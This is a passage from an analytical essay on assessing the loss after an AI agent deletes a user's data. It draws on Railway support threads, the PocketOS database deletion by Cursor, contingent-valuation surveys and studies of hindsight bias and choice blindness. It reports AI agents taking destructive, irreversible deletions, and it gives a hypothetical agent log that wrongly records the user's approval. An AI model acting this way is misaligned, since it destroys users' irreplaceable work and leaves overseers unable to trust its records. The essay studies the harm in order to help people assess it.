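Steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0.81 get a combined score of 0.81, and adding one irreversible step lowers it to 0. The system never carries out the steps, and Kang and colleagues describe the result as a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that it would work. In one set of runs, a version that could find no inverses for the agent's changes, and so refused almost all of them, improved task scores about as much as the full system did. These runs give a reviewer little reason to trust the combined score as a measure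 of recoverability. The proposed steps could still be a useful plan to try on a copy.

### When a host says that data is permanently gone

Reviewers often have to rely on a cloud host to tell them whether a copy exists. Railway's public support record shows why they should ask the host exactly what it means.

On 13 April 2026, the customer antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong storage volume through Railway's API. The volume held live business data, and the customer asked for any snapshot from before the deletion. A Railway employee replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period" and quoted the warning in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*. The employee did not mention searching for a copy, though a search might have been mentioned in a duplicate thread.

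Eleven days later, Cursor deleted PocketOS's data with the same command, and Railway recovered it. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. But around March, another employee had told a customer that Railway did not keep automatic snapshots or backups of volumes, according to *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a thread started by grygoriiperkhun9075. The employee may have meant backups that customers could ask for.

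On 1 May, after the PocketOS recovery, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) still described the old command as having removed volumes "with no recovery path". That makes sense as a description of what customers could do themselves, but it can't mean that no copy ever survived. "Permanently deleted" may mean that the customer can't undo the deletion, that staff won't search the backups, or that nobody has a copy, and only the last is a fact about the data. The reply is therefore weak evidence that Railway couldn't have recovered the volume deleted on 13 April, though none of this proves that it could have.

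In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, later asked for the help that PocketOS had received. A command inside the customer's database had destroyed the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's science education business. Someone who may not have worked for Railway replied that Railway had safeguards against the deletion of a whole volume, which was what PocketOS's agent had done, but that docrocket-mad's volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, and Railway could not reverse individual commands.

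That distinction explains why the ordinary safeguard did not apply. An offsite copy made before the command would have contained the records no matter how they were later lost, but it was unclear from the reply whether anyone had looked for one. The customer had copied the database files before any restart and was trying to rebuild the records from the database's log of changes. The thread closed before the outcome was known.

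A host can also be wrong when it says a backup is intact. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway told mycal2 in June 2026 that two backups of a dental website's database were intact. Five days later, it said both had captured an already empty database. Staff then rebuilt records for nine dental practices from deleted data still on the disk, but could not recover some photo galleries and opening hours. A reviewer should not count a backup as a surviving copy until somebody has opened it and found the data.

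What can be restored may also change within days. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has kept volumes for 48 hours after they are deleted through its API. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating a deletion that had already worked, because the volume still appeared in the list during that period. After 48 hours, the system destroys the data on the disk, according to Abdelwahab in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. A reviewer should therefore record both what could have been restored just after the deletion and what can be restored now.

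### Grading the translator's archive

Waghmare and Sufi's rules classify an action by its worst effect. If no copy of the recordings survives, deleting the whole archive is R4, even though software can rebuild 12 of its 40 GB. Grading each part separately is more informative, for example when the reviewer finds no backup but the translator had emailed some of the drafts to an editor.

| Part | What the reviewer finds | Class | What the translator can no longer do |
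|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB of cache | The software and its source files remain, and rebuilding takes an hour | R2 | Nothing, once the software has rebuilt it |
| 25 GB of recordings | No copy has turned up, and a recovery program found nothing | R4 | Play the interviews, check quotations against them or share them |
| 3 GB of drafts | Some are in the translator's sent mail, some only with the editor, and the rest are gone | R1, R3 and R4 respectively | Consult the drafts that nobody kept |

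The cache is R2, not R1, because the software makes a new cache instead of restoring the old files. The recordings would move to R1 if the translator found them in a cloud service's deleted-items folder, or to R3 if only the service's staff could retrieve them. Interviewing the same people again would count as R2 only if the translator accepted the new recordings as equivalent and could put a limit on the cost. The new recordings probably wouldn't be adequate for someone checking a quotation from a published book.

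Some uses of the drafts depend on having several of them. The translator can reuse a discarded sentence from a single surviving draft, but may need three or four versions, including ones that existed only in the archive, to show an editor how a disputed passage changed over time.

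## Asking the principal after the loss

Once the reviewer knows that no copy of the recordings survives, they can ask the translator, "Did you need them?", but the answer would be hard to interpret. A translator with no plans for the recordings would say no, even if the recordings had option value. A translator who is angry with the agent, or hopes for compensation, loses nothing by saying yes. The answer is also only useful if the translator remembers what was in the archive, because nobody can say whether they needed a recording they have forgotten.

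In a better interview, the translator first names what they can without help, then picks out anything else they recognise from a list. The interviewer then asks what they would have done with each item and what they would give up to have it back. The closest evidence on how to do this comes from research on how well people list their own goals and from surveys that put a price on environmental damage.

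### What people leave out of their own lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a prepared list of 28, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. A ticked objective with no match was one the student recognised but had not recalled.

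The researchers ran the study three times, with small changes. The figures are averages per person.

| Decision | People | Objectives recalled | Objectives only recognised | Importance of those only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 4.0 of the top ten |
| Choosing an MBA, ranked a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 3.8 of the top ten |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 out of 9, against 7.4 for those recalled |

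People left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked, and many of those were important to them. In the first study, 71 per cent had left out at least one of their own top five. In the second, students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35 per cent had left out the objective they ranked first. The internship students, who were making a real choice at the time, had a week to think about it and got a reminder halfway through, but did no better.

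If a translator who cared about the recordings would likewise have mentioned them about half the time, silence would lower a 50 per cent chance that the translator cared to about 33 per cent. But Bond and colleagues had asked people to list everything that mattered. People probably mention less of what matters to them in a hurried request to free disk space, so silence there is weaker evidence that the translator didn't care.

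Organisations have the same problem. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of a new software company owned by Seagate. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and each executive had mentioned 36 per cent of them on average. Bond and colleagues write that the executives later recognised the rest as relevant, but their evidence is that the group agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Some executives may have privately doubted particular items. Even so, a reviewer who interviews one manager about a company's lost files will probably miss uses that a colleague would have named.

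### When a list creates the value

A person may tick an item because they had always cared about it but had forgotten it, or because it sounds sensible now that somebody has mentioned it, and the reviewer can't tell which from the tick. If the reviewer reads out "checking quotations, making a radio programme, donating the interviews to an archive", the translator may agree to all three without ever having been interested in radio.

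Bond and colleagues doubted that their students were ticking items to look thorough, because the students were anonymous and rated the extra objectives highly. They also added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the internship students' rating task. Nobody had mentioned it, and it scored 2.9 out of 9, which suggests the students were paying attention. But the bogus objective was not on the list from which they had ticked items, so the study does not show how many would have ticked it.

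Only five students had ticked another item in the same task, "helps me improve my communication skills", but it averaged 4.7 when all the students had to rate it. Students who had passed over the item gave it some weight when asked how important it was. So if a reviewer asks how much a lost folder mattered and gets a middling answer, the folder may not have mattered at all. A principal claiming compensation also has a reason to exaggerate, which the students did not.

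A reviewer should ask the open question before showing the principal any list of files or uses. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports an experiment in which some students saw four sample objectives before writing their own. They did not list reliably more objectives of their own than students who saw no samples, and they later ticked more objectives that they had missed (10.8 against 7.9). The samples may have kept their attention on similar ideas.

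Asking a second time helps, but how much depends heavily on the wording. Students who were only asked to review their lists added an average of 0.55 objectives. Those who first read that people typically list fewer than half of their important objectives added 2.77, and those who were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. On average, students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones.

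Those results came from people preparing for a decision, when an extra idea does little harm, but after a loss an extra idea becomes part of a complaint against somebody. People listed more objectives when they were asked for more, so a reviewer who asks for nine lost uses will probably be given more of them than a reviewer who asks for three, regardless of what was in the archive. It would be safer to tell the translator that people often forget things and that it is fine to have nothing to add.

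Broad categories, such as work, family and legal matters, are less suggestive than a list of particular uses. When Bond and colleagues asked people why they had missed objectives, about half said they had focused too narrowly. Categories might widen the search, but students given both categories and the warning about incomplete lists did not add reliably more objectives than students given only the warning.

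### Putting a price on damage that nobody had priced

Contingent valuation is a survey method for estimating the value of things that have no market price. Interviewers describe something, such as a plan to protect a coastline, and ask people whether they would pay a stated amount for it. It is the most developed way to price losses that nobody had priced beforehand, and governments and courts have had to consider it because of large oil spills.

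In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The state paid for a national survey to estimate the passive-use value the public had lost. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* how they developed the survey over 18 months, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys.

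Interviewers spoke to 1,043 people in their homes. They used almost half of a 40-minute interview to describe the damage and a plan for escort ships that would prevent another such spill. They then asked each person how they would vote if the plan cost their household a one-off tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, assigned at random. At $10, 67 per cent said they would vote for the plan, and at $120, 34 per cent did. Interviewers then asked about a higher amount after a yes and a lower one after a no.

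The team took several precautions against inflated answers. Before the vote, interviewers read out other people's reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important uses for the money. They showed no photographs of oiled birds. The researchers counted "not sure" as a no, and interviewers later let people who had only weakly supported the plan withdraw their votes. Interviewers also told people about three species with no reported deaths, because some people in the trials had assumed that the oil had harmed those species. A translator might likewise assume that the agent had deleted a folder that is still there.

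The researchers estimated that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they presented as a lower bound. Using a cautious estimate of the average payment instead of the median gave $4.87 billion, and a fitted curve gave $7.19 billion. The highest total was therefore more than two and a half times the lowest, though all three came from the same votes. All three totals estimate what people would pay to prevent a second spill, which is not quite the same as what they lost in the first.

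While writing rules for assessing damage from oil spills, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of social scientists whether contingent valuation surveys were any use. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that good surveys could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". They recommended random samples, personal interviews and a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost. They also recommended that interviewers remind people of undamaged alternatives and other uses for the money, and ask why they voted as they did.

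The panel would call a survey's findings unreliable if it had any of five faults:

- many people refused to take part or to answer the main question;
- the answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage;
- people did not understand the task;
- they did not believe that the damaged area would recover as described;
- interviewers did not follow up the votes, or people's explanations did not refer to the plan's cost or value.

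The panel also advised against asking people to name the largest amount they would pay. People rarely put a price on such things, so small details of the question can sway their answers, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. The same problems would arise if a reviewer asked the translator, "How much were the recordings worth to you?"

The method was still in use for the next very large spill, from the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Conversable Economist's *Contingent valuation and the Deepwater Horizon spill* (2018) reports that Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors published an overview of their survey in *Science* in April 2017, putting the damage at $17.2 billion. Co-author Kerry Smith described this as the amount households would pay to prevent another spill like it, in an interview reproduced in W. P. Carey School of Business'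 *Value of damage caused by BP oil spill* (2017), and said the team had worked for NOAA as part of an official damage assessment. Bishop's own department claimed in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Putting a value on natural assets* (2017) that the survey answered criticisms of earlier assessments, though not all economists agree that any survey can.

### Are the answers real?

In 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman argued that contingent valuation still had three serious problems. People say they would pay more than they really would. They demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. And their answers hardly depend on how much of the thing they are asked to value. He thought many respondents made up their answers during the interview. The objections were not new, and the NOAA panel had already seen much of the evidence on both sides.

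Arrow and colleagues describe a study of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawned. Researchers asked one group whether they would donate money to keep the water flowing, and gave another group a real chance to donate. More people said they would donate than did, but among those who said yes, the amounts were similar in both groups. In another study, a survey overestimated how many strawberries people would buy by up to 50 per cent. Arrow and colleagues accepted that surveys tend to overstate what people will pay, but replied that firms use similar surveys to plan new products, and that cautious design can offset some or all of the error. This defence works better for groups than for individuals, because an average discount from the Montana study would not tell a reviewer whether this translator would really pay.

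In one study, people would pay on average as much to save 2,000 migrating birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Critics concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. Defenders pointed out that the researchers had described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 per cent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 per cent, so both losses may have sounded small.

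Carson and colleagues reported that people were willing to pay more if they expected more damage without the escort ships, and less if they doubted the plan would work. This is some evidence that the answers depended on what was at stake. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who care more about the sea may both expect worse damage and offer more money. A scope test avoids this problem by describing losses of different sizes to separate random groups and comparing what each group would pay. A reviewer with one translator cannot run one. Asking the same person about several sizes is a poor substitute because, as the panel warned, people can then make their answers consistent whether or not the amounts are realistic.

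What people would pay to keep something differs from what they would accept for its loss, so the asker has to choose the right question. The panel agreed that the correct measure of damage already done is the smallest compensation people would accept, but it recommended asking what they would pay, because they might give unrealistically high answers about compensation. Carson and colleagues add that people find the idea of selling a public resource implausible because they don't think they own it.

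The translator owned the recordings, so it would make sense to ask how much compensation they would want. But that question would still invite a high answer, and an honest answer to it could be very different from an honest answer about what they would pay. A translator with $500 in savings can't offer more than $500 without borrowing, but might have refused $3,000 for the recordings the day before the agent deleted them. What the translator would pay is therefore a cautious estimate of the recordings' value, especially if the translator has little money. The reviewer should write down which question produced the figure.

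These objections are good reasons for distrusting a precise price, but not for skipping the interview. Carson and colleagues argue that ignoring passive-use value would let a company damage protected places at little or no cost. Similarly, a reviewer who never asks about unused files has in effect valued them at zero. A principal's account of what they would have done with a file is also easier to check than a sum of money, because the reviewer may be able to compare it with a contract or deadline, or ask someone else.

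### An interview in five steps

The following interview combines methods from both literatures. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but only with business students and in work on oil spills, and the full sequence is a proposal. The reviewer should carry out the first step soon, before the principal forgets what was there, but leave questions about money until it is clear what can be restored. The NOAA panel similarly wanted enough time to pass after a spill for people to find a full recovery believable.

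1. Open recall comes first. The reviewer asks what the translator remembers being in the archive and what they might have done with it, without showing any filenames. A day later, the reviewer mentions that people often forget things and asks if there is anything to add. If the principal is an organisation, the reviewer interviews several people separately. Bond and colleagues tested open listing and a second request, though their most effective wording was more insistent than this.

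2. Neutral prompts come next. The reviewer offers broad categories, and then a shuffled list that mixes things from the archive with decoys, which are plausible things that the agent never deleted. Some decoys should be things that never existed, such as video of interviews that the translator only recorded as audio. A file that is still on the disk makes a worse decoy, because the translator may have a real use for it. The reviewer says in advance that some items were never in the archive, and asks which ones the translator would have used.

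   If the translator picks a share h of the real items and a share f of the decoys, a rough estimate of the share they would have picked for better reasons than that it was on the list is

   t = (h − f) / (1 − f).

Suppose the translator picks 9 of 12 real items and 4 of 8 decoys. Then h is 0.75, f is 0.5 and t is 0.5, which suggests that about six of the real items mattered, not nine. The formula does not show which six, so items that the translator named in the first step deserve more weight. The formula also assumes that the decoys are about as tempting as real items that did not matter. Bond and colleagues tested recognition from a list, but they used a bogus objective to check attention. Using decoys to correct a claim of loss is an inference from their work.

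3. The reviewer then asks about uses, dates and likelihoods. For each item, the translator says what they would have done with it, by when, how likely that seemed on the day before the deletion, and what else would have served. The reviewer does the arithmetic. If there was a 30 per cent chance of needing a recording to check a quotation, and doing without it would have meant a $400 trip to interview the speaker again, that use was worth about $120. The panel advised leaving calculations about time to experts because ordinary respondents were unlikely to do them well. That was advice and not a test, and neither literature shows that people can give accurate likelihoods for files they have just lost.

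4. The trade-offs should involve real costs. If a data-recovery firm would charge $600 to attempt a rescue, the reviewer asks whether the translator would pay that from their own money. The reviewer first mentions any transcripts or other substitutes that survive, and asks what the translator would go without to pay the bill. Where possible, the offer should be genuine. The reviewer also asks for the reason behind the answer, because a translator may refuse simply because they think the agent's developer should pay. In the Exxon Valdez survey, 18 per cent of people said without prompting that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and adjusting for them raised the median from $30 to $37. Researchers have tested yes-or-no questions about a stated cost on large samples, but a single principal's answer has no average to steady it.

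5. A consistency check comes last, after a week or more. The reviewer repeats a few questions in a different order and lets the translator revise any answer up or down. The reviewer also asks about part of the loss and then all of it. If the translator would pay $200 for the recordings and $200 for the recordings and drafts together, the drafts may have been worthless to them, or $200 may be the sum they name for any loss. The reasons they give can help to tell these apart. Carson and colleagues got almost identical results when another organisation repeated their national survey two years later. But that survey used a new sample, so it showed that the public's answers were stable, not that any one person would answer the same way twice.

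## How a loss changes what the principal says it was worth

The translator may sincerely call the recordings priceless the day after the deletion and clutter six months later. People tend to make peace with a loss they cannot undo, but they may want a thing more while they still have a chance of getting it back. Owners also value their things more highly than other people do, and may name an even higher price if somebody else is going to pay. Psychologists have tested several of these effects, but mostly with snapshots, posters and speed limits, which are very different from a lost archive.

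### Growing fond of what is left

For *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert ran a photography course for Harvard students. Each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them, printed two, and gave one print away, supposedly for the course's files in England. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. All of them rated how much they preferred one print to the other before choosing and again a few days later.

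Gilbert and Ebert analysed the later ratings of 25 students. Students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other, than those who could still swap (r = 0.45, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). By about the eleventh day nobody could swap any more, but a gap remained (r = 0.39), though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Another 30 students, who only predicted their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

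These students knew the rule before they chose, so those whose choice was final may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out with 60 other students, who ranked nine art posters and could take home the one they had ranked third or fourth. They learned only after choosing whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 who could not exchange their poster had moved it up their rankings by an average of 0.71 places, and the 15 who could had moved it down by 0.07. The other 31 students made predictions.

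Johansson (2013) explains that when people rate things, choose one and rate them again, their ratings can seem to move towards the choice even if choosing changed nothing. This is because a first rating is imprecise, and the choice gives further information about what the person liked all along. This statistical effect is unlikely to explain the poster result, because the two groups differed only in what they heard after choosing.

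*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, reports that people are consistently less satisfied with decisions they can reverse. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found that this effect depends on whether people are choosing by quality or by taste. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the photography course study, and because it had only 12 to 15 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

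The students also willingly gave up one print and kept another that they liked about as much. The translator made no such choice and has no second set of recordings. But if the transcripts survive, the translator may come to value them more and feel that they are all anyone needs, which would make the recordings seem less valuable.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences, in which a person who cannot have something stops wanting it without deciding to or noticing why. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less and from learning more about the thing. On his account, an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the thing becomes available again, whereas a preference based on experience is more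 likely to last.

If a copy turns up, the translator's reaction can test this. Suppose the translator says the loss doesn't matter, and then a friend finds the interviews on an old laptop. If the translator immediately starts planning a radio programme, the earlier indifference was probably sour grapes. If no copy turns up, the reviewer can still ask what the translator would do if one arrived tomorrow, though a hypothetical answer is weaker evidence.

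The fox changed its belief about the grapes, not its taste for sweet ones. The translator might likewise decide that the sound was too poor to use. The reviewer can check that belief against a clip the translator once sent to a colleague, but a remark like "I never cared for radio anyway" is much harder to check.

### While the loss might still be undone

People sometimes want something more when it is forbidden, which psychologists call reactance. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record more highly after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that whether people resist a restriction or talk themselves into accepting it depends on whether the restriction is certain.

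In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read only this. A second also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would lower them if a majority of officials voted to, which was likely. Compared with the first group, students told the change was definite liked it more (a standardised effect of 0.26). Those told it was likely liked it less (−0.18), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and infrequent drivers showed neither effect.

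The second study asked 258 people in the United States about using a phone while driving. People who read that a ban was certain rated phone use as less important to them than people who read nothing about a ban did. Those who read that a ban was only likely rated phone use as more important. The same news about India made no clear difference to other participants' ratings, which makes it less likely that people were simply treating the news as a hint about whether a ban was a good idea.

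If the same thing happens with lost data, the translator will value the recordings most while a recovery firm is still examining the disk and least after the firm gives up, even though their possible uses would be the same at both times. It may also be harder to stop thinking about an open question. Two experiments in *Keeping one's options open* found that a decision people could still change stayed more active in their thoughts and used up working memory.

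But the people in these studies were reacting to an announcement and had not yet lost anything. Laurin and colleagues accept that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when the restrictions are certain. Losing the only recording of somebody who has died might be one of these. They also suggest that people's beliefs about a restriction may matter more than the facts. For example, a translator who has read about PocketOS getting its database back may keep hoping long after the recovery firm has given up.

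The reviewer's wording may also affect the valuation. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction. A reviewer who begins with "the agent took these from you" may therefore get a higher valuation than one who begins with "tell me about the interviews".

### Why owners name a higher price

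People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which is called the endowment effect. Gilbert and Ebert cite work by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, among others, as evidence that people value a prize more within moments of winning it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Owners think of selling as a loss and buyers think of buying as a gain, which would help explain why people demand so much more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

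The owner's price may still be right. The agent deleted recordings that belonged to someone, and that person's attachment to them was real before the deletion. The price is too high if the owner expects to suffer more than they will. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, argue that people often make this mistake. Someone who refuses a favourable bet because they expect losing to hurt too much gives up money, and if losing would have hurt less than they expected, they have not gained happiness either.

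People make similar mistakes about lost jobs, failed exams and the end of relationships. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) gives two causes. People forget that other events will take up their attention, and they fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened. Some of the apparent error may come from how researchers measure it, a possibility that *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) re-examined. Still, asking "How much will you miss them?" the day after the deletion is likely to get a high answer. It is then a prediction, whereas "When did you last need one?", asked six months later, is about actual events.

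These findings probably apply to lost data better than the poster experiment does, since losing a job is at least as serious as losing an archive. But they are about feelings, and a translator who feels better about losing an archive still cannot check a quotation against it.

A principal who hopes for compensation from the agent's developer has a more obvious reason to exaggerate the loss. A principal may also have a reason to understate it. For example, an employee who forgot to make backups may tell a manager that nothing important was on the disk.

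While a rescue is still possible, the developer can test the translator's claim about what the recordings are worth by offering a choice. Suppose a recovery firm charges $600 and has an even chance of success. The developer offers either to pay the firm or to give the translator the $600. If the translator cares only about the average outcome, the rescue is the better choice only if the recordings are worth more than $1,200. A translator who has claimed $5,000 but takes the cash should have a good explanation, such as overdue rent or doubts about the firm.

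### Remembering that one always knew

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. This is hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975 with short accounts of historical events. He told some readers how an episode had ended and then asked how likely each possible ending had been. They rated the ending they had heard as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

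More than 150 articles and chapters on hindsight bias, and two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had appeared by the time Blank, Musch and Pohl wrote their overview, *Hindsight Bias*. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiments, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the bias among 890 people, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is moderately large. Pinto (2024) did not find it, and neither did Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*. The bias is probably real, given the size of the successful replication and the many other studies, but a reviewer should not assume that every principal has it.

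In the earlier example of the $400 trip, a recording was worth about $120 because the translator had a 30 per cent chance of needing it. Once the publisher has queried a quotation, the translator may sincerely remember having thought the chance was 60 per cent, which doubles the recording's apparent worth to $240. The translator really does have to pay for the trip, but a reviewer judging what the option was worth on the day of the deletion needs the original 30 per cent.

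The bias may also depend on what caused the outcome. In a 1991 experiment by Wasserman and colleagues, it appeared when participants read that the winning troops' discipline had decided a battle, but not when they read that a freak downpour had. So the translator may be more likely to remember expecting a query if it came because the book was controversial than if it came because an editor happened to notice one odd sentence.

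Bernstein (2011) gives a real example. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, Michael Brown, who had been director of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, recalled his feelings from the day before: "I knew in my gut this was the bad one." He may have known, but we can't tell from his memory alone, without something he wrote or said before the storm.

### Explaining a choice one never made

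Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

People noticed 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) straight away, and no more than 26 per cent when those they reported later are included. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

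Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, think that many people notice when their choice has been switched but keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed them the wrong picture eight times. They objected to 56 per cent of the switches. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified more than four-fifths of the switches they had not objected to, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at switches they did not mention, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

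In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, the 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they had let pass. Some may therefore really have missed the switches, rather than noticing them and keeping quiet. In either case, they were giving reasons for a choice they had not made.

A reviewer could prompt the same kind of answer by accident. Suppose the translator approved deleting only the cache, but the agent's log wrongly records that they approved deleting the interview recordings. If the reviewer asks, "Why did you decide to delete the recordings?", the translator may reply that they were old and the transcripts were enough. The translator may have forgotten what they approved, or may not want to dispute the log. The reply would look like evidence that the recordings did not matter. It is safer to ask what the translator remembers approving before showing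 them the log.

Deleting one's own work matters much more than choosing a face, so the translator might be quicker to object. The evidence on this is mixed. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a switch if they had been confident in their choice. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents noticed a similarly small share of switches at the time, whether the choice was more relevant to them (11.1 per cent) or less (9.5 per cent). Warning the translator that logs can be wrong may not help much. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, which tested 119 people, warnings led to earlier detection but not to more of it.

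### Getting an answer that the loss has not coloured

The reviewer can ask the translator to rate how much the recordings matter, from 0 to 10, while the recovery firm is still working and again after it reports. If the speed-limit findings apply here, the first rating will tend to be too high and the second too low. The reviewer learns more from a translator who says 8 and then 3 than from one interviewed only after the firm gives up. No experiment shows that the true value is halfway between the two ratings, so the reviewer should keep both and note what the translator believed about recovery each time.

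An answer may still be distorted even if it stays the same a week later. In the photography study, the students' greater fondness for the print they kept had hardly changed after more than a week. After several months, the reviewer can ask the translator about specific times they wanted a recording and what they did instead.

Another translator who still has their own interview recordings can help. The reviewer should ask what they expect to do with the recordings, not how they would feel if an agent deleted them, since people predict such feelings badly. If they have not heard about the publisher's query, they can also help check for hindsight bias. The reviewer describes the book and the archive as they stood the day before the deletion, then asks how likely a query was. This follows Fischhoff's comparison between people who know the outcome and people who do not. Because the other translator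 still owns their recordings, the endowment effect may raise any price they name. Their work may also differ from the first translator's in ways that matter.

Records made before the deletion are more reliable, because anger or relief at the loss can't have changed them. If old correspondence shows that publishers queried quotations in three of the translator's last ten books, a 30 per cent chance of a query is easier to defend than a 60 per cent chance estimated from memory. A contract might also show that the translator had to keep source material for two years. The reviewer should search the correspondence directly where possible, since a translator seeking compensation may hand over a message that describes the tapes as essential and withhold one that describes them as junk.

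### When the translator has learned something

The translator may also value the recordings less because they have learned something since the deletion. Suppose two queries arrive in the following year, the translator answers both from the transcripts, and they now say the recordings were worth $50, not $120. This looks like learning, because the translator can point to the queries and the reviewer can read the replies. In the phone study, by contrast, people changed how important they said phone use was without learning anything new about their own need for a phone. If the translator's valuation falls and they can't name anything that happened in between, sour grapes is a more likely explanation.

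Learning can also raise a valuation. The translator may discover that the transcriber left out half of one interview, so the recording was the only complete version. The higher valuation would then be based on a new fact about the archive, and the reviewer should not dismiss it as resentment.

Even a sincere change of mind may not show what the reviewer needs to know, which is how much the option was worth when the agent closed it off. If the translator could not have known in advance that the transcripts would be enough, the chance to use the recordings may still have been worth $120 on the day the agent deleted them. But if the transcripts had been complete and available all along, $120 was too high from the start, and the translator's later figure is the better estimate.

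## What behaviour before and after the loss reveals

Besides old correspondence, a list of recently opened files or a receipt for a bigger disk can show how the translator treated the recordings before the deletion, when nobody was asking about them. What the translator later did to get them back is also evidence. Revealed preferences like these can be hard to interpret, because the same conduct may have several explanations and an unused option may have left no trace.

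### Traces from before the loss

Access records are the most direct evidence. If the translator played four recordings in the month before the deletion, the archive was in use. A recent "last opened" date is weaker evidence, because a virus scanner may have opened the file.

If the translator chose what to back up, the backups are evidence of what they valued. The reviewer found no copy of the recordings. That suggests the translator valued the recordings less if they had backed up contracts and manuscripts but left the recordings out, but it shows very little if they never backed up anything.

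Effort and spending can be evidence that the recordings mattered to the translator. A translator who spent hours renaming every file with the speaker and date, or typing an index, probably valued the files. If the translator also bought a $90 disk two years ago, when deleting the recordings would have freed enough space, that suggests the recordings were worth at least $90 to keep, provided the translator knew that deleting them was an alternative. Copying them by hand to a new computer would be similar evidence, but not if migration software had copied everything automatically.

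A file's type may be a poor guide to its value. *The Applicability of a Use Value-Based File Retention Method* (Wijnhoven, Amrit and Bax, 2011) reports a case study in which a file's value had no significant relation to its type but a strong relation to the position of the person who used it. A reviewer should therefore not assume that audio files matter more than spreadsheets, or the reverse.

### An unbroken vase

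Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, devised an algorithm that infers people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. If she hadn't cared about it, she might well have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact. The algorithm is for a robot that is about to act, but a reviewer can reason the same way about the state of a disk just before a deletion.

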